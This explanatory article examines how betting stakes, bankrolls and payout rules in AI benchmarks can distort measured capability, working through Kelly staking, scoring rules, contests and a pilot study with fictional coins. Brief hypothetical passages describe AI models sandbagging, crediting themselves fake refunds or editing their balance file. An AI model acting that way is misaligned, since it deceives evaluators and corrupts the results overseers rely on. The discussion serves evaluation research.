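# Scored stakes and bankrolls in AI evaluations: how they can distort measured capability

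## What stakes and bankrolls are, and what they might distort

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, bet fictional coins on whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Each model started with 1,000,000 coins, could bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and was told to finish with as large a balance as possible.

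An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Most evaluations count right answers or completed tasks. Some, like Todasco's, also give the system something to lose. The stake is the amount it risks on one answer or action. If stakes come out of a running balance and winnings go back into it, that balance is the bankroll. A payout rule turns answers and stakes into gains and losses. A model that loses its whole bankroll has reached ruin, which usually ends the run. A run, which some papers call a "seed", is one complete pass of a model through the test.

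A model can finish such a test with a large balance because it forecasts well, because it made reckless bets that happened to win, or because it found a way to credit its own account. The final balance doesn't show which of these happened, so it is unclear how much of it evaluators should attribute to ability.

### The main forms

The mildest form of stake comes from school examinations. A right answer earns a mark, a wrong answer loses one, and a blank leaves the score unchanged. The model starts with no points, but every answer still puts a mark at risk, so skipping a question can be the better choice. For example, a model that is 40% sure of an answer loses marks on average by giving it.

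An evaluator can also let the model choose how much to risk. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring) that tests how well models know their own limits. Models stake points in proportion to their confidence, and the scoring penalises overconfident errors. When each wager is separate, a loss lowers the score, but the model can still stake just as much on the next question.

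A model loses that freedom once its balance carries over. Early losses shrink the stakes it can place later, and gains and losses compound. If it loses half of 100 coins and then wins half of what remains, it has 75. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) makes a case for accepting this, arguing that when two forecasting models carry their balances through a series of games, the bankroll acts as a memory of how well each has forecast so far. The title refers to Kelly staking, betting the fraction of the bankroll that maximises its expected logarithmic growth. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kelly name for a test in which models bet through a season of English football.

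In a simulated business, a stake can be a stock order or an advertising campaign, where the model spends money now for revenue that may not come. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a vending machine for a simulated year and scores it by its bank balance. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the model a software company with $1 million and no customers. It scores the model on cash in hand after 500 simulated days and ends the simulation early if cash falls below zero. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 vending machines over 180 days, and its score includes unexpired stock, valued at cost, as well as cash. Counting stock greatly changes which strategies make sense, because filling the warehouse on the last day ruins a cash-only score but barely affects an *AutoVend* score.

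Some evaluations are contests that rank models by what they have at the end. The models in *Prediction Arena* (2026) trade on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on future events, and are compared by account value, which is cash plus the current worth of open positions. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) presents poker as a test of risk management in which models have to overcome the luck of the deal. Ranking can also encourage risky play, since a player in second place with one hand left has little reason to protect that position if only the winner gets noticed.

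### Why evaluators use them

Todasco used stakes to measure the model's confidence. A plain "yes" looks the same whether the model puts the chance at 55% or 95%, but a stake can rise and fall with its belief. An evaluator can also ask for a probability directly and grade it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score when the forecaster reports the probability it actually believes. Todasco proposes this as a next step, keeping the play money as intuitive feedback.

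Long tasks give a different reason for scoring in money. A model that runs a business for a simulated year makes many decisions, most of which have no right answer to mark, and a money balance combines their effects into one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the balance in Vending-Bench 2 as a "single headline metric", and Andon Labs says it clarified the scoring so that agents know exactly what to optimise for. A money score is also easy to check. Grady and colleagues note that theirs is calculated from match results and odds, without a second AI system as a judge.

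The single number has a cost, which Shi and colleagues concede. Final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

### What goes into a final balance

Measured capability is the ability that evaluators attribute to a model based on its score, which can differ from the ability the model has. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with general capabilities. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. One requirement, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), is that results correlate with tests of similar phenomena and only with those. A forecasting score that also correlates with how readily a model gambles would fail this requirement.

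*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured conditions. On that view, if changing only the starting balance changes how several models rank, the ranking reflects something besides skill at the task.

A final balance depends on ability, risk attitude, luck and rule-breaking, so models that predict equally well can end with very different balances. Suppose two models each start with 100 coins and make ten bets at even odds, and both predict correctly 60% of the time. The cautious model stakes 10 coins on every bet and ends with 120 on average. The bold model stakes its whole balance every time. It has about a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and finishing with 102,400 coins, and otherwise it ends with zero. Its average is about 619 coins, roughly five times the cautious model's, but its typical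 run ends at zero. Which model bets better depends on whether "maximise your balance" refers to the average run or the typical run, which the phrase leaves unclear.

Risk attitude is how much average gain an agent will give up for safety. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measure it by having an agent choose between a gamble and each of a range of sure payments. For example, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing is worth 10 on average. A risk-averse agent will accept a sure 8 instead. A risk-neutral agent gives up the gamble only for more than 10, and a risk-seeking agent may gamble even when offered a sure 12. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that someone who picks the small sure sum may dislike risk or may simply have no use for a large one.

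Through bad luck, the cautious model wins four bets or fewer in about one run in six, despite its 60% accuracy, and finishes at least 20 coins down. Evaluators average over several runs to reduce this noise. Epoch AI's headline score for Vending-Bench 2, for example, is an average of five runs. Averaging five runs helps a good deal for the cautious model but does almost nothing for the bold one, because about 97 times in 100 all five of its runs would end in ruin, and in the remaining cases the average would be 20,480 coins or more.

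A model that predicts no better than chance could still beat both of the others by breaking the rules and editing the file that holds its balance.

*Prediction Arena* assumes that models that can spot mispriced markets will reach higher account values than those that can't. This seems reasonable over enough trades with sensible stakes, but less so for a single run. Grady and colleagues point out that even a forecaster more accurate than the public can be ruined by misjudging its advantage on some of its bets.

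### The suspected distortions

Variance-seeking means choosing a wider spread of outcomes without a higher average result. For example, a model in a two-player poker contest might have 400 chips against a rival's 600 with one hand left. Betting all 400 on a fair coin flip would keep its average result at 400 chips and give it an even chance of finishing first. The model would end up either winning or bankrupt, and neither result would be much evidence of its poker skill.

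In bankroll preservation, a model stakes little or nothing to protect its balance, so its results don't show its ability. For example, a model that forecasts football well might start with 100 coins, bet one coin on each match to avoid going broke, and end the season with 104. KellyBench partly prevents this by requiring at least one bet per matchday, so models cannot abstain, but it still allows penny bets.

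Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Suppose a model finds a note on the test machine saying that its developers will restrict any system that bets too well. The model works out good forecasts but does not report them, and it stakes only one coin on each match.

Reward hacking is raising the score by a route the test's designers did not intend. For example, if the refund tool in a simulated shop pays out without checking that a sale took place, a model might issue itself refunds until it tops the leaderboard. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test or simulation, can affect both reward hacking and sandbagging. A model has no reason to hide its ability if it has not noticed that it is being tested. If it thinks the shop is a game, it may issue the refunds because it believes there is no real customer to cheat.

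The preserving model, which is protecting its coins, and the sandbagging model, which is concealing its skill, both make one-coin bets from August to May and finish with a balance near 100. An evaluator with only the logs would rate them alike. A weak forecaster could produce the same log for a good reason. Bookmakers build a margin into their odds, so a model whose forecasts are no better than the market's loses money on average by betting, and its best choice is the smallest permitted stake. Betting small is then a sign of some competence, because the model has judged its own forecasts correctly.

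A control condition, meaning the same task without the feature under test, separates some of these explanations. If the evaluator removes the coins and asks for plain forecasts, the model that was preserving its coins should forecast well, and the weak model's forecasts should be ordinary. The sandbagging model may well still do badly, because it is responding to being tested rather than to the coins.

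### What play money can mean to a model

Economists who run experiments on people usually pay them according to how they play. The reasoning comes from induced value theory, which gives monetary incentives a crucial role in human experiments, as *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Tokens have value because participants can exchange them for cash.

A language model does not keep what it wins in an evaluation. Todasco acknowledges that LLMCoin exists only in the fictional world of the experiment, and Mikaelson and colleagues say their tokens have "no intrinsic meaning outside the experimental context". Even in Prediction Arena, where one group of models trades with real capital and another with simulated capital, no model has anything to spend the proceeds on.

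Within a run, the coins limit what the model can stake later, and running out of them ends the game. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes binding incentives, which introduce a material reward structure into the task, from verbal ones, which restate an objective the agent already has. A bankroll that ends the game when it runs out is binding in this sense, but a statement that a correct answer is worth a million coins is not binding if there is no balance behind it.

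Since the coins have no value to the model outside the prompt, any effect they have must come from instructions, from training or from imitation of human text. Most simply, the prompt asks for a large balance, and the model pursues one as it would any other request. Training can add habits that the prompt doesn't ask for. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, may induce a caution that grows with the consequences of a decision. They also suggest imitation, since models learn from text by people who take more care over large sums than small ones. *Artificial Effort* (2026) likewise gives training on human-created content as the reason a verbal offer of money might affect a model's performance.

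Asking a model whether it would like more coins does not settle whether coins motivate it. A model that consistently picks one outcome over another has revealed a ranking, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) stresses that a ranking does not establish that the preferred outcome motivates the model while it works.

Each possible source of an effect of stakes predicts different results, though the sources may be hard to separate in practice. If the effect comes from the instruction, it should fade when an evaluator deletes the words about maximising but keeps the coins. If it comes from imitation, the model should bet differently with dollars than with tokens at identical odds. If it is a habit from post-training, the same model should behave differently before and after that stage.

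## What each payout rule rewards, in theory

The payout rule determines which stakes are best for a model, whatever leads it to pursue coins. The examples below assume an agent that knows its true chances and pursues its score without mistakes. They show what a rule rewards, but they aren't evidence that language models respond to it. A real model may misread the rule, miscalculate, or bet like the people in its training text.

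### One bet at even odds

Suppose an agent has 100 coins and a 60% chance of winning a bet at even odds. It gains an average of 0.2 coins for each coin it stakes, so its balance averages 110 if it stakes 50 and 120 if it stakes all 100. A risk-neutral agent therefore stakes everything. It would also stake everything at 51%, for an average gain of two coins, and nothing at 49%, so its stake shows only whether it thinks it has an advantage. Penalties for wrong answers in an exam give similarly coarse information, since the candidate either answers or leaves a blank.

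A more cautious bettor's stake can carry more information. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler whose private wire brings the results of baseball games while bets are still open. If the wire never errs, the gambler should stake everything and double the money with each game. Kelly also considered a wire that sometimes errs. If it is right 60% of the time, staking everything still gives the highest average capital, which grows by 20% a bet. But the first wrong result leaves the gambler broke, and in an endless series of bets a wrong result is certain to come.

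Kelly looked at the growth rate of the capital instead. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the bankroll each time, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so in the long run only the share of wins and losses matters. With a winning chance p, the logarithm of the bankroll grows on average by

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

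per bet. Raising f slightly adds to the growth from wins at the rate p/(1 + f) and takes away from it through losses at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − f). Growth peaks where the two rates are equal, which happens at f = 2p − 1. At 60%, that is a fifth of the bankroll, or 20 coins out of 100.

The table shows the results of different betting habits over 100 such bets, starting from 100 coins. The last column gives the balance after 60 wins and 40 losses, which is the typical record at these odds.

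| Share of bankroll staked each time | Average balance after 100 bets | Balance after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 724 | 450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 5,050 | 749 |
| 40% | about 220,000 | 78 |
| 100% | about 8.3 billion | 0 |

The huge averages in the lower rows again come from very rare runs, and the typical run does best with a stake of a fifth. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) lists maximising the median and reaching large goals in the shortest time among the good properties of Kelly staking. The bad properties it lists include extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks favourable.

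Overconfidence makes those large bets dangerous. A Kelly bettor who is 95% sure stakes 90 of its 100 coins. If its true chance of winning is only 60%, and it keeps making the same mistake, its bankroll shrinks by about 41% per bet over a long series. Grady and colleagues mention that Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount because the estimates behind it might be wrong. So a small stake may mean that the agent has little confidence in the bet, or that it doesn't trust its own probability estimate.

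The Kelly fraction also depends on the odds. If a winning bet pays r coins for each coin staked, the fraction is (rp − (1 − p))/r. A 30% chance at odds of three to one has the same average gain as the 60% bet, 0.2 coins per coin staked. But it wins half as often, and the Kelly stake falls from 20 coins to under seven.

An evaluator can't infer an agent's confidence from a stake of 20 coins at even odds without knowing how the agent sizes its bets. That stake implies 60% confidence if the agent bets the Kelly amount, 70% if it bets half the Kelly amount, and 55% if it bets double.

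Limits on stakes hide still more about a bettor's confidence. Todasco capped each bet at a tenth of the starting balance. At even odds, a Kelly bettor that is 55% sure stakes a tenth of its bankroll. On the first question, it would therefore stake the maximum whether it was 56% or 95% sure, and the evaluator couldn't tell these beliefs apart.

The case for Kelly staking also depends on winnings going back into the bankroll. Kelly illustrated this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on whatever gives the highest average return, because a loss this week doesn't reduce next week's stake. The same holds for a test that gives the model fresh points to wager on every question. Over 100 such questions, each with a 60% chance of a correct answer, good and bad luck largely even out, so staking only a fifth of each allowance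 would mostly reduce the model's gains.

### When a bankroll works as a forecasting score

A bankroll is a good measure of forecasting under some conditions. Suppose the agent must spread all its coins over the possible outcomes at fair odds, which leave the bookmaker no margin. If the odds treat two outcomes as equally likely, each pays twice the stake. An agent with 100 coins that gives heads a 60% chance puts 60 on heads and 40 on tails, and ends with 120 or 80. Staking 20 on heads and keeping the other 80 would give the same result, so this is Kelly staking in another form.

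Let b be the share of the bankroll that the agent put on the outcome that occurred, and q the probability that the odds implied for that outcome. The bankroll is multiplied by b/q, so its logarithm changes by log b − log q. The agent can't control log q. Log b is the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. This rule is proper, so an agent that wants the highest expected logarithm of its bankroll should divide its bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it believes.

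Grady and colleagues build on this connection in KellyBench, where the reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. They show that expected growth equals the distance of the market's probabilities from the truth minus the distance of the model's. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between true and stated probabilities.

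Suppose the true chance is 60% and the market's odds imply 50%. A model that estimates 60% and stakes accordingly grows its bankroll by about 2% per bet. One that estimates 65% grows it by about 1.5%. One that estimates 70% loses roughly 0.2% per bet, even though it always backs the side the market underprices, because its ten-point overestimate reduces growth slightly more than the market's ten-point underestimate adds to it.

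If two models both follow Kelly's formula at fair odds, the one with the better total logarithmic score always finishes with more coins. This is the strongest theoretical argument for scoring forecasters by their bankrolls, and it underlies the claim in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* that a bankroll works as a memory of past forecasts. The guarantee fails if the models size their bets differently. In the table above, the agents staking 10% and 20% could make identical forecasts and still finish with 450 and 749 coins.

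A bookmaker's margin weakens the connection too. Grady and colleagues put the margin in KellyBench's odds at around 5.3%. In a market with two equally likely outcomes, that margin cuts the return on each coin staked on the winner from 2.00 coins to 1.90. A bettor then gains on average only if the chance of winning is above 52.6%, and a bettor who puts that chance at 60% has a Kelly stake of about 16 coins instead of 20. A Kelly bettor whose belief is between 47.4% and 52.6% stakes nothing, so forecasters who say 48% and 52% would have identical bankrolls but different probability scores.

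### Risk aversion and honest forecasts

Asking for probabilities under a proper scoring rule removes the need to interpret stakes, but risk attitude can still bias the answers. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) points out that proper scoring rules, as traditionally used, are valid only for agents that maximise expected value.

In an experiment reported in *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010), people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, chose among payments that depended on dice rolls, so the researchers knew the true probabilities. Each choice corresponded to a reported probability. Under the basic payout rule, reporting 80% earned 3,840 CFA francs if the event happened and 1,440 if it didn't, while reporting 50% earned 3,000 either way. For an event with a true chance of 80%, reporting 80% earned 3,360 francs on average, 360 more than reporting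 50%. Someone who dislikes risk might still prefer the sure 3,000, or report a probability somewhere in between.

Armantier and Treich prove that under every standard proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, a risk-averse agent shifts its report towards 50%, and a more risk-averse agent shifts it further. A risk-seeking agent reports probabilities that are too extreme. A rule is "standard" here if a report of 50% pays the same whether or not the event happens.

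The size of the shift can be large. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive an exact formula for the logarithmic rule and one common type of risk aversion, in which an agent's dislike of a given gamble does not depend on its wealth. If the agent believes the chance is p, its best report is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(1 + αb)))

where α is the strength of its risk aversion and b is how much it earns per unit of score. When α times b equals 1, an agent that believes 80% reports 67%. When the product is 3, it reports 59%. An evaluator who receives a report of 67% can't tell whether it came from a risk-neutral agent that believes it or a risk-averse agent that believes 80%.

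Kelly staking avoids this distortion, even though a Kelly bettor is risk-averse about coins. At fair odds, that risk aversion leads it to spread its coins in proportion to the probabilities it believes. If an evaluator instead paid the same agent its logarithmic score plus a constant, in coins, the agent's risk aversion would add to the effect of the logarithm already in the rule, and its reports would move towards 50%.

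In the formula, smaller payments bring reports closer to the truth. Halving b in the first example moves the report from 67% to 72%. But Armantier and Treich warn against relying on this, because for some risk attitudes, smaller payments make the bias worse. In their experiment, multiplying the payments by ten pushed reports further towards 50%. The largest payment in that version was slightly more than the average monthly starting salary of a university graduate.

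Another group saw the tenfold payments but knew they were imaginary, and received a flat fee. Their reports were less biased than those in the basic version, but noisier. This is probably the experimental condition most like a model playing for points, though the evidence is from people.

Adding a bet to a scored forecast can also distort the forecast. Suppose a test asks for a probability, lets the model bet on the same event at even odds, and pays both into one balance. A risk-averse agent can use the forecast as insurance for the bet. Armantier and Treich show that over a range of beliefs, its best report is exactly 50%, while the size of its bet varies with its belief, so an evaluator who looked only at the forecasts would conclude that the agent knew nothing.

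The people in the experiment did this in part. They bet more on likely events and reported lower probabilities for them than people who could not bet, although their reports were never completely flat. A plain bonus for one outcome also lowered the reported chance of that outcome. The whole experiment had 301 subjects. The theory generally predicted the direction of the biases better than their size. In theory, paying in lottery tickets for a single prize would remove the effect of risk attitude, but Armantier and Treich note doubts about whether it does so in practice.

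### Ruin and the last round

Ruin takes away every later chance to earn, but a risk-neutral agent will still risk it if it can stake as much as it likes on good bets. Suppose two of the 60% bets remain. Staking the whole balance on the last bet grows it by 20% on average, so the best first stake is the one that gives the highest average balance going into that bet. If the agent has 100 coins, staking 50 now leads to a final average of 132. Staking all 100 leads to 144, even counting the runs that end at zero after the first bet.

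The agent has reason to be cautious when staying in the game brings income that does not grow with its balance. Suppose a simulated shop has 100 coins. It earns 20 coins a week as long as it holds at least 50, and closes for good if it falls below that. The agent that manages the shop gets one chance during the run to make the 60% bet.

If the bet is offered with ten weeks to go, losing everything also means losing 200 coins of future income. Staking all 100 coins gives a 60% chance of finishing with 400, an average of 240. Refusing the bet gives a certain 300. Staking 50 gives an average of 310, the highest of the three, because the shop survives even if the bet loses. If the bet is offered after the last week's income has arrived, the averages are 120 for staking everything, 110 for staking 50 and 100 for refusing. The agent should then stake everything, because it has no future income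 to lose.

The switch from staking 50 to staking everything happens late. Staking 50 is still better with two weeks of income to come, by 150 to 144, but staking everything is better with one week left, by 132 to 130.

A limit on stakes can have a similar effect, since a large bankroll is then worth less per coin than a small one. Suppose an agent with 100 coins faces a series of the 60% bets and can stake at most 100 on each. With three or fewer bets left, it should stake everything. With four left, it should stake 75 and keep 25. This caution raises the average final balance only from 154.1 to 155.2, so a model that staked everything with four bets left would be making only a minor mistake.

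The last round matters in evaluations where the model knows the fixed length, such as a simulated year. An agent that maximises its average balance may run a business carefully for months and then gamble it on the final day. Its attitude to risk would be the same throughout, but an evaluator who read only part of the log could judge it reckless or prudent, depending on whether that part included the final day.

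A Kelly bettor stakes 20% in the last round, as in every other round, because each bet contributes to the logarithm of its final bankroll in the same way. Kelly conceded that not everyone has to follow this policy. If the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

### Playing to reach a target

Some tests have a pass mark. Suppose an agent starts with 100 coins, passes if it reaches 200, and fails if it runs out. It can make as many even-money bets as it likes, but it wins each one only 45% of the time. An agent scored on its average balance should refuse to bet, since it would lose an average of 0.1 coins for each coin staked. An agent scored on passing has to bet, and its chance of passing depends heavily on how it bets.

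Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two strategies for this game. In timid play, the gambler makes the same small bet each time, while in bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A bold gambler who starts with 100 coins makes a single bet and reaches the target 45% of the time.

For timid play, the chance of success is ((q/p)^x − 1)/((q/p)^a − 1), where p is the chance of winning a bet, q is the chance of losing it, and x and a are the starting balance and the target, both counted in bets. With bets of 10 coins, x is 10 and a is 20, so the chance is about 12%. With bets of one coin, it is about two in a billion.

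Timid play does so badly because it bets far more money on an unfair game. By Siegrist's formula for the length of play, a gambler who bets 10 coins at a time makes about 76 bets on average before reaching 200 coins or zero. Those bets total about 760 coins, and each coin staked loses 0.1 coins on average, so the gambler loses about 76 of the original 100 coins on average. The bold gambler stakes 100 coins once and loses 10 on average.

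A gambler using bold play stakes no more than it needs to reach its target. With 150 coins and a target of 200, it stakes 50. If it loses, it still has 100 and can stake that. Its chance of reaching 200 is 45% plus 45% of the remaining 55%, or about 70%, compared with about 35% if it bets 10 coins at a time. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play in an unfair game of this kind.

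When the agent has the advantage, the order reverses. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, an agent that starts with 100 coins succeeds 55% of the time if it stakes everything at once and about 88% of the time if it bets 10 at a time. Many small bets let the advantage add up, and with no time limit the smallest permitted bet gives the best chance.

Under a pass mark, an agent with no advantage has the most reason to bet big, and a skilled one has reason to bet small. Large bets are a sign of confidence under Kelly staking, so an evaluator who read them the same way under a pass mark would mistake the weaker forecaster for the more confident one. The pass rate is also a weaker measure of skill when agents bet boldly. If a 45% forecaster and a 55% forecaster both stake everything, they pass 45% and 55% of the time, but with bets of 10 coins they pass 12% and 88% of the time.

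A deadline also changes which strategy is best. If the 55% forecaster has only 20 bets, staking 10 coins each time gets it to 200 in about 7% of runs. It would do far better by staking everything on the first bet, despite its advantage. Evaluations usually have a time limit, so even a skilled agent may need to take large risks to reach an ambitious target.

Survival can act as a target too. Suppose a simulated company has 10 coins left and a bill for 20 due tomorrow, and the run ends if it can't pay. An even-money bet that wins 45% of the time loses money on average, but staking all 10 coins on it gives the company a 45% chance of surviving, while doing nothing guarantees that the run ends. A model that took only sensible risks while the company was solvent might therefore start gambling once the company was in trouble, without any change in the model's aims.

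### Playing to finish first

In a contest, the balance a player needs to win depends on how the other players do. Suppose nine rivals are certain to finish on 105 coins and a tenth player has 100, with one bet left on a fair coin flip. If it does nothing, it comes last. If it stakes all 100, it has a 50% chance of finishing on 200 and winning. Its average balance is 100 either way, so taking the bet is variance-seeking.

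The player does not need to stake so much. A six-coin bet has the same 50% chance of winning, and would take it to 106 coins if it won or 94 if it lost. Ranking rewards taking enough risk to pass the leader, and more risk helps only if rivals may gamble too. Suppose all ten players start with 100 coins, the other nine each stake everything on a separate coin flip, and a random draw settles ties. If the tenth does the same, it wins 10% of the time. If it stakes everything twice in a row, it has a 25% chance of reaching 400 coins and beating everyone.

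A player in the lead has the opposite incentive. If it has 300 coins, its only rival has 200, and one bet remains, it can guarantee a win by copying the rival's bet, because both then gain or lose the same amount. The leader's last bet would reflect the rival's forecast, so an evaluator would learn nothing from it about the leader's own.

Contests between forecasters have a similar problem even when no one bets anything. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating someone else. In their model, these forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than the probabilities they believe.

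*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, where only the better score wins. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen. If it reports more than 90% instead, it wins if the event happens, which raises its chance of winning, by its own estimate, from 20% to 80%.

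Under the quadratic rule, which subtracts the squared error from 1, exaggerating lowers the expected score only slightly. The 80% forecaster has an expected score of 0.84 if it reports honestly and about 0.82 if it reports 95%, but reporting 95% quadruples its chance of winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that such exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. An evaluator using such a contest to study overconfidence might therefore mistake strategic exaggeration for poor calibration.

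People do play contests this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball games on the machine learning site Kaggle. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula, without any randomness, can make honesty strictly the best choice in every situation. Such a contest has a limited number of possible winners, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. Their own designs choose the winner partly by lottery.

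All of this assumes the player knows it is in a contest. A model betting alone in a test may not know that someone will later rank it against others, in which case the ranking gives it no incentive. But the ranking still favors players whose results vary widely. In the example with nine rivals on 105, the coin-flipper tops the leaderboard half the time, whether or not it knows about the ranking. If an evaluator averages each player over 25 runs, the coin-flipper still comes first about 35% of the time. A developer who tries ten betting agents and keeps the one with the most coins is likely to pick a reckless one more often than its ability warrants.

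### The rules compared

| Payout rule | Best behaviour | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Average final balance (60% chance, even odds) | Stake all 100 coins | The stake doesn't show how confident the agent is, and in a long series the typical run ends in ruin |
| Logarithm of the final balance (same bet) | Stake 20 coins | Agents with equal forecasts but different staking habits finish with different balances |
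| Proper scoring rule | Report true beliefs, if risk-neutral | A risk-averse agent that believes 80% may report 67% |
| Fixed income until ruin | Keep enough to survive, then stake everything after the last income | The same agent looks prudent early and reckless at the end |
| Reaching 200 coins from 100 | Stake everything at 45% per bet; make small bets at 55% if time allows | The weaker forecaster has more reason to bet big, and passes 45% of the time |
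| Finishing first | Stake enough to pass the leader; copy the rival if ahead | A player with no skill can win half the time, and forecasters exaggerate |

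## The same task with and without play money

The theory does not settle whether play money changes how language models behave. Todasco's pilot study tested this by having models forecast the same outcomes with and without a fictional currency, LLMCoin, to bet.

Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, such as finding a lowest common multiple or deciding whether a number is prime. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then forecast which answers were right. They saw each question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each round the forecasters learned which answers were right.

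In the control condition, the three forecasters replied only yes or no. In the staked condition, they also bet up to 100,000 coins on each forecast, from a bankroll that started at 1,000,000. Their total stakes in a round could not exceed their bankroll. Each forecaster completed three runs per condition, for a total of nine runs and 5,400 forecasts in each condition.

### Accuracy with and without coins

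At even odds, the forecast most likely to be right is also the one that earns the most coins on average. A perfectly rational forecaster would therefore give the same yes-or-no answers in both conditions. Any difference in accuracy must come from how the models react to the prompt or the feedback.

The forecasters were right 81.5% of the time with coins and 79.1% without. If coins made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time (p = .089), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The gap also changed direction during the runs.

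| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With coins | 75.3% | 79.1% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| Without coins | 79.4% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| Difference in points | −4.1 | +4.5 | +4.4 | +4.9 |

Round 1 is the cleanest comparison because the forecasters had not yet received any feedback, and in that round forecasts were worse with coins. A t-test on the nine first-round scores in each condition gives p ≈ .05, so the evidence that coins hurt at the start is, if anything, slightly stronger than the evidence that they helped overall. But nobody planned that test in advance, and nine runs per condition is very few.

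Accuracy rose by 12.0 points from the first round to the last with coins, compared with 2.9 points without (p = .011). Todasco suggests that a drop in the bankroll may be a "louder" signal than a wrong answer. But almost all of the extra improvement with coins came between rounds 1 and 2. From round 2 to round 4, accuracy rose by 8.1 points with coins and 7.6 without, so the coins don't seem to have sped up learning throughout.

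The forecasters probably just learned which answering models were usually right. Four of the six models got between 90% and 97% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. A forecaster that always predicted that the four strong models would be right and the two weak ones wrong, without reading the questions, would have scored 86.2%, higher than any of the 18 runs.

In the staked runs, the models moved closer to this rule. They predicted a right answer from the weak models about 31% of the time, compared with 48% in the control runs. Two Mistral runs and one Qwen run with coins also have identical scores in the last three rounds (80.0%, 88.0% and 89.3%), most likely because the models in all three had adopted the rule. The coins may have led the models to use a cruder strategy that happened to work better on these questions. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures could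 mistake that for better judgement.

### What else differed

The conditions differed in the model's assigned role and stated goal as well as in the coins. The control prompt addressed the model as a "careful forecaster" and asked for as many correct predictions as possible. The staked prompt addressed it as an "expert gambler and forecaster" that hoped to earn a lot of LLMCoin. Either difference could affect the forecasts even without the coins.

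Evidence from tasks other than forecasting shows that such wording can improve a model's work, even when only the persona changes. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. In one test, the prompt ended by calling the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the "world-class" version in 61.2% of comparisons, excluding ties.

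The staked task was also harder because a forecaster had to choose 150 stakes per round and keep their total within its bankroll. Todasco had planned to use Kimi K2 Thinking as the third forecaster but replaced it with Qwen because it repeatedly stalled in the staked runs. The comparison therefore leaves out the one model that staking clearly hindered. In three other runs, the forecaster overspent its bankroll by about 0.2%. This hardly affects the results, but a forecasting test should not depend on whether a model can add 150 numbers.

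### Stakes as a sign of confidence

Todasco puts more weight on the stakes themselves than on the gain in accuracy. Larger bets were right more often:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The models placed these bets without any special training for the task, which older models needed. *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2022) tested four earlier language models on choices between simple bets. They could pick the favourable bet only after training on bets with an identical structure, and their performance fell by more than 25% on average when the structure changed.

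Some of the pattern in Todasco's table probably has little to do with confidence in particular forecasts. Bankrolls grew during the runs, so forecasters could place larger bets in the later rounds, when accuracy was higher anyway. The average stake could not exceed 6,667 coins in round 1, but by round 4 the average bankroll allowed about 29,000.

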